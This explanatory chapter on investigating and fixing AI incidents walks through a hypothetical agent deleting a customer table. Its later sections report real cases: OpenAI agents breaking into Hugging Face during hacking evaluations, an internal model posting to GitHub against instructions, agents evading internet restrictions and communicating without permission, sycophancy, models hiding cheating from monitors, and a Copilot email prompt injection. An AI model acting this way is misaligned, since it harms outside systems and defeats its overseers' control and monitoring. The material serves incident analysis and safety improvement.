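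*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reporting of certain incidents to an independent body as part of a hybrid system. It seems sensible to require companies to report serious harm under their own names and to let them report near misses in confidence. Mandatory reporting is necessary because a company with something to hide won't volunteer it, and confidential reporting is also needed because legislators can't list every event worth learning from.

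A confidential scheme would not have helped Services Australia, though. As far as anyone knows, the agent's intrusion harmed no patient, so OpenAI might have treated it as a near miss and reported it to an independent body, which would have removed the names. The portal would still have had a weakness that any attacker could use. Whatever else a law requires, an organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs to hear of it directly, within days, from someone who can answer its questions.

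## Finding causes and changing the design

To answer questions about an incident, a company has to find out what happened and why. Suppose the company in the running example has added the rule planned in its hazard log, so the database refuses to delete any table containing a customer who paid in the past month. The log now lists wrongful deletion as "controlled". On 3 March, a programmer asks the agent to remove old test records, and the agent deletes a table called "trial_annual". The table held records of 400 customers who had signed up through a free trial and pay once a year. None had paid in the past month, so the rule did not stop the deletion.

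### Reconstructing the event

The investigator starts from the harm and works backwards through the logs. She notes which record supports each entry in her timeline, so that she can tell what she knows from what she has assumed:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:02 | The programmer asks the agent to remove old test records | Event log |
| 10:04 | The agent lists the tables and writes that those with "trial" in their names hold test data | Event log, including the agent's written reasoning |
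| 10:05 | The agent drafts the deletion, and the reviewer allows it | Reviewer's log |
| 10:05 | The database finds no payment from the past month and deletes the table | Database log |
| 4 March, 02:00 | The nightly comparison reports no wrongful deletions | Monitoring record |
| 12 March, 09:30 | A customer complains that she can't log in | Support ticket |
| 12 March, 16:00 | The operations team restores the table from a backup | Backup firm's log |

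The customers lost access for nine days, but the company recovered all their data, so the event was a near miss for permanent data loss.

The entry for 4 March is surprising because the comparison exists to catch such deletions. The engineer who wrote the comparison had reused the rule's definition of a customer as someone who paid in the past month, so the safeguard and the indicator that should have revealed its failure had the same gap. The outside firm keeps each backup for 30 days, so if nobody had complained, the last copy of the table would have expired in early April.

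Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date without defining it. Here, that could mean 12 March, when the harm ended, or the later date when someone closed the gap in the rule.

The investigator also needs the system as it was at the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep change logs for each model version and record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. The important tool here is the database, so she restores a copy of it as it was just before 10:02 on 3 March.

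### Why a rerun may end differently

She gives the agent the same request on this copy, and it removes only test records. The log may still be accurate, because a language model's output is partly random and one different word early on can lead to different commands. Huo and colleagues add that a developer who sees a failure once may be unable to tell whether a real defect, chance or the environment caused it. Her copy may also be imperfect, for example if another agent was using the live database during the original run.

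She therefore repeats the request 50 times, and the agent deletes "trial_annual" in six runs. The estimated rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 24%, so the event was unlikely but not extremely rare.

Repeated runs can also show when the outcome became likely. The investigator keeps the recorded steps up to a certain point and lets the agent continue from there:

| Starting point | Runs that deleted the table (of 50) |
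|---|---|
| The programmer's request | 6 |
| After the agent has listed the tables | 7 |
| After it has written that "trial" tables hold test data | 44 |

Seeing the table names alone made little difference, but once the agent had written that sentence, it was almost certain to delete the table. To test whether the sentence helps cause the mistake or only accompanies it, she replaces it with "I don't know what the trial tables hold". If the agent then deletes the table in only two of 50 runs, the sentence very probably contributed.

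The same runs help her test a remedy. Suppose she makes a change and the agent then deletes the table in none of 50 runs. If the rate were still 12%, she would see this result only 0.2% of the time, so the change almost certainly helped. But the new rate could still be as high as 6%, and she would need 300 runs without a deletion to lower that bound to 1%. A smaller improvement takes more runs to detect. She needs about 350 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%.

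### One root cause or several conditions

The deletion required the agent's misunderstanding, a misleading table name, a credential that could delete whole tables, a reviewer that saw only the text of the command, and a rule that did not account for annual customers. The table would have survived if any of these had been different, so there is no basis in the facts for calling any one of them the root cause. Asking the provider for a better model would address only the agent's misunderstanding.

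Searching for a root cause makes a team continue past the first symptom, and some faults do have one dominant cause, such as the compiler bug in 2025 that made Claude discard the most probable next word. The draft of the EU's code of practice that Ezell and colleagues quote requires a "root cause analysis" as well as the contributing factors.

But the search tends to end at whatever is most visible, often the model or the person who typed the request. A better model would not have closed the gap in the rule and the nightly comparison, so the next mistake could still have gone unnoticed for 30 days. A list of conditions can also grow too long, and include conditions as remote as the company's decision to have a database. The investigator can limit it to conditions that someone can change and whose absence would have prevented or shortened the harm. Each condition then needs an owner, because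 people can easily leave the work to others when a finding says that everyone contributed.

Ezell and colleagues provide a framework for finding such conditions when an agent is involved. It has three types of factor:

| Type of factor | What it covers | In this event |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | The standing instructions don't explain how to recognise test data |
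| Contextual | The task, the tools and the available information | The table's name was misleading, and the agent's credential could delete whole tables |
| Cognitive error | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action | The agent concluded from a name alone that the table held test data, which is a failure of understanding |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a flaw that investigators can observe in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They regard these errors as closest to the incident, while system and contextual factors explain why the errors arise.

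Without internal records, investigators using the framework may be unable to identify the cause of a failure. In 2025, security researchers found that hidden instructions in a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft corrected the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These errors could require different remedies, so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's correction was adequate.

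For the deleted table, the framework explains the agent's mistake better than it explains the nine days that followed, which resulted from the company's monitoring. Ezell and colleagues describe an aviation classification as a model for such work. It has separate levels for supervision and the organisation, and the investigator should add both. Ezell and colleagues illustrate their framework with the Copilot case but do not test whether two investigators would classify an incident the same way.

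### Automated diagnosis

An agent's log may contain hundreds of steps, and a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Language models can read such a log quickly, but they are poor at finding the decisive step. Huo and colleagues describe *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark of failures in teams of agents. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

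The benchmark tested three strategies for finding the error in a log: reading the whole log at once, judging it step by step, and repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error. Narrowing a 200-step log to one step by halving takes about eight decisions, and all of them must be right because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half. If each decision has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 43%.

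More recent methods give the model more help. AgentRx (2026) has a language model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and passes the violations to another model for judgement. A company that has done an STPA already has some of these constraints. Another 2026 method hides the parts of a coding agent's log that are unrelated to the failure. Even so, Huo and colleagues conclude that the best models achieve only modest accuracy. The company can still use them to suggest which steps to replay. Replaying five suggested steps 50 times each takes 250 runs, compared with 10,000 for all 200 steps.

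Records of earlier faults can also suggest where to look for a cause. Shah and colleagues searched the 385 faults in their study for symptoms and causes that often occur together. For example, requests that fail for lack of authorisation often occur alongside poor handling of expired credentials. Such patterns do not prove what caused a particular failure, and the study found that poor error handling and sparse logs often hide the cause.

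*AIR* (2026) tests an automatic incident-response system on a coding agent, an embodied agent and an agent that operates a computer. It measures separately how often the system detects an incident, repairs the damage and writes a rule that prevents the same incident in later runs. Separate measures are useful because a company can be good at restoring deleted tables without preventing further deletions. *AIR* reports robust results for the coding agent. But a rule that blocked all deletions would also prevent a repeat, so the company should measure how many harmless commands a new rule blocks.

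### Six kinds of remedy

Remedies differ in what they change:

| Remedy | What it changes | In the running example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the product | Switch the agent off | Programmers delete records by hand and make their own mistakes |
| Return to an earlier version | The model or the software around it | Use last month's model | Old faults come back |
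| Narrower permissions | What the product is able to do | Let the agent delete only records marked as test data | The agent can't do some legitimate work |
| Altered instructions | What the model reads before each task | Tell the agent to check for contracts before it deletes anything | The model may not follow them |
| Retraining | The model itself | The provider trains the agent to ask about ambiguous names | It is slow and may change other behaviour |
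| Redesign | How the parts of the product work together | Hide deleted tables for 30 days before erasing them | It takes work and may create new hazards |

The quickest fix is rarely the best permanent one. On 12 March, the company needs only minutes to remove the agent's permission to delete, and can then take the time to design a better fix. An earlier version of the model would not have helped much, because the rule and the comparison would have had the same gap.

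Changes to an AI system's instructions take effect quickly, including any mistakes in them. Ezell and colleagues note that, in May 2025, a change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A company should therefore test changes to instructions as carefully as changes to code.

### Revising the hazard log

The company decides to narrow the agent's permissions and redesign deletion. Its hazard log entry for wrongful deletion changes as follows:

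| Field | Before 3 March | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent and the reviewer mistake a table of recent customers for test data | The agent, the reviewer and the database rule all treat annual customers as test data or inactive |
| Constraint | The agent must not delete a table that holds needed records | The agent may delete only records that a programmer has marked as test data |
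| Control | The database refuses to delete tables with a payment in the past month | The database refuses to delete unmarked records and hides deleted tables for 30 days |
| Assumption | None recorded about how often customers pay | Only programmers can set the mark |
| Test | Try to delete a table of monthly customers | Try to delete an unmarked table of annual customers, and replay the request of 3 March 300 times |
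| Indicator | Missing records of customers who paid in the past month | Customers with a valid contract but no record in the live database, with a threshold of one |
| Status | Controlled | Open until the new controls pass the tests |

The old rule assumed that every current customer had paid in the past month. Nobody had logged this assumption, which is probably why nobody questioned it. The new constraint is also safer when the company overlooks something. Under the old rule, the agent could delete any table that the rule didn't classify as valuable, whereas now it can delete only tables that someone has marked as worthless. The new indicator uses contracts instead of payments, so a mistake in the marks won't also hide the resulting deletion.

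The 300 replays are still necessary, even though the database would block the command. They measure how often the agent drafts the command, and the company should know whether it is relying entirely on the database block.

### When a fix creates a hazard

Before the change, deleting a table freed disk space at once. After it, hidden tables stay on the disk for 30 days. If the agent removes 60 gigabytes a week and the disk has 200 gigabytes free, the disk fills up after about 23 days, a week before the first table expires. The fix would therefore make running out of disk space routine. The earlier analysis of unknown scenarios included an agent that ran out of space and made room by deleting a backup waiting for upload.

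The team can find problems with the redesign by treating it as a new system and repeating the relevant steps of STPA. Erasing a hidden table is a new control action, and it can happen too early or too late. The team then moves hidden tables to separate storage, removes the agent's permission to delete backups, and sets an alarm for low disk space. It also has to store the labels that mark tables as test data where the agent can't change them. Otherwise, an agent whose deletion fails might label the table as test data and try again.

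Retraining can make a hazard harder to see. If a model's written reasoning reveals that it plans to cheat, a developer may want to penalise such reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that strong penalties can lead models to hide the behaviour. Monitors would then report fewer problems while the cheating continued.

### Approving changes in advance

A company needs different rules for stopping a product and for starting it again. Anyone on call should be able to take away the agent's permission to delete, because a mistaken stop loses only a few hours of work. Before the permission is restored, the agent should pass the new tests and a second person should approve.

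Some changes to regulated products also need outside approval. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device usually needs a new decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is inconvenient for manufacturers that want to retrain AI software every year. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another application.

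The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. For a sepsis program, they could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Contents | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites | Retrain once a year on each hospital's recent patients, with the same inputs |
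| Modification protocol | Methods for data, retraining, evaluation and release, with criteria for acceptance | Find at least 80% of sepsis cases in every age group, and start with one ward |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Retraining could help patients on average but make detection worse for young ones |

If a retrained version fails the criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to change the device's intended use, for example by turning a program that warns doctors into one that starts antibiotics by itself. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

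A precise criterion can still be weak. Suppose the test data include 15 young patients with sepsis, so the program must find 12 of them. A version that finds only 60% of such patients in the long run would pass 9% of the time, while one that finds 80% would fail 35% of the time. The protocol should therefore specify the number of patients in each group. It should also specify how to count patients whom doctors treated early because of a warning.

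The plan works only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee, so it will often not cover an urgent repair after an unexpected incident. Such a plan would also be hard to write for a general-purpose chatbot, because one update can change its answers to almost any question.

Manufacturers clearly use these plans. In February 2020, the FDA authorised a program that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart, together with such a plan, and it highlighted the program in its 2021 action plan for AI medical software. Evidence that the plans make updates safer is much harder to find. Because the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again, outsiders usually can't see how many updates it made, how many failed the criteria, or how patients fared afterwards.

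### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a model update that flattered users. Offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly mention flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for flattery. The company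 decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together, rather than any single one, weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Testing changes separately would miss such an interaction, and testing every pair of even ten changes would mean testing 45 combinations.

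The trial also had a weakness similar to the gap in the nightly comparison. It used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If the model had learned to please people at the expense of their interests, that fault would have improved its results in the trial.

OpenAI watched early use for two days and recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

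OpenAI can now block a release because of problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality. It can do so even if its only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if users like the new version. The company also promised to add tests for flattery, to try some updates with volunteers first, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Giving more weight to impressions will sometimes delay good updates. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers' doubts have proved unfounded, so outsiders can't judge how serious this drawback is.

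Simon Willison, a software developer, had criticised OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin". He was much more satisfied with this later account and compared it to a good post-mortem of an outage (Willison, 2025).

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published an account of the internal model that had posted its results on GitHub against instructions. The account describes a complete cycle from failure to changed design. OpenAI noticed the behaviour while monitoring limited use, then paused access. It does not give the date of the pause, but says it had begun restoring access several weeks before the account appeared.

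Besides adding the new tests and the monitor for whole sessions, OpenAI retrained the model. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember instructions helped them keep to the user's wishes. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It reports that improving results on the tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in use, and that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access.

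When OpenAI replayed the old situations to check the new safeguards, the model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour again. OpenAI attributes this to randomness and to imperfect reconstruction of the original conditions. If the model misbehaves in only 12 of 20 replays, the other eight do not test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour, so the team should count only the 12.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

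The account appeared on the same day that OpenAI connected other models of its own with a far more serious incident. During tests of their hacking skills, its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the alarm of 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes from the company's technical report:

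| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices unauthorised internet access and an agent using an unapproved message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, but agents regain internet access |
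| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had the first signs about seven weeks before it began stopping the evaluations, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

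OpenAI lists several contributing factors. Training had sometimes rewarded models for solving tasks in unintended ways. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. They also communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The company had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these evaluations, and its staff had not escalated early warnings properly.

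OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the misbehaviour, since agents also spend longer on hard tasks and have more time to discuss them. But it was a good reason to train models to stop or ask for help when a task appears broken.

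METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated separately, though not fully independently, since OpenAI (2026) had said in July that their assessment would inform its own report. Both reports appeared on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on cheating, but it too found that most agents already had the answer and continued because they believed, wrongly, that the scoring would check their method. Hiding the answers better would therefore have addressed only part of the problem.

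On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, of the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to both the intrusion and early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

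OpenAI also changed its rules, and must now monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models of Astra's class, it must do so whenever they use tools for any purpose. If a severe alarm goes off and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

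The 30-minute rule is perhaps the most useful of these changes because it makes stopping the default unless staff have a reason to continue. On 27 June, the default was apparently to continue the evaluation.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because during the investigation the company improved its monitor's ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour. In a test built after the incident, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, which suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a lot.

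### Do the lessons last?

A period without incidents after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Suppose wrongful deletions of one kind used to occur about every four months. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of four months without one, and the company would have to wait a year for that chance to fall to 5%. The company can find out sooner whether the fix works by keeping the replay of 3 March among its permanent tests and running it whenever the model, the instructions or the database changes.

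When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in July, the security team removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route, but agents had regained internet access by the day the work was finished. The repair addressed one scenario without changing the conditions that led to it, including models that kept trying to get access and evaluations that ran without the usual monitoring.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run again got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents during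 the summer.

Whether the September incident was a recurrence depends on how broadly one defines the failure. In STPA terms, the hazard was the same, an agent under training acting outside its permitted environment, but the scenario was different. A company that counts only identical scenarios as recurrences will conclude that its fixes always work. Sidhu and colleagues list counting repeated failures as an open problem in their field.

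There is also evidence that OpenAI has learned something. In April 2025 it released a model despite doubts about its behaviour. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. It promised better quality evaluations after the faults of 2025, but the following spring its evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems that users were reporting.

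Lessons can also fail to spread within a firm. OpenAI had added a monitor to its long-running model after seeing it evade restrictions, but in July it did not monitor the reasoning of other models during hacking tests. The people responsible for one system may not treat an incident with a colleague's system as evidence about their own.

When one firm publishes an account of an incident, other firms can act on it quickly. Anthropic began searching its old evaluations two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three intrusions by its own models. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI's account gave other companies something specific to look for in records they already had. Less prominent events have no comparable effect, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near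 misses in AI. For example, Railway extended its deletion delay to cover deletions made through its interface only after PocketOS lost its database, although another customer had publicly reported a lost volume eleven days earlier.
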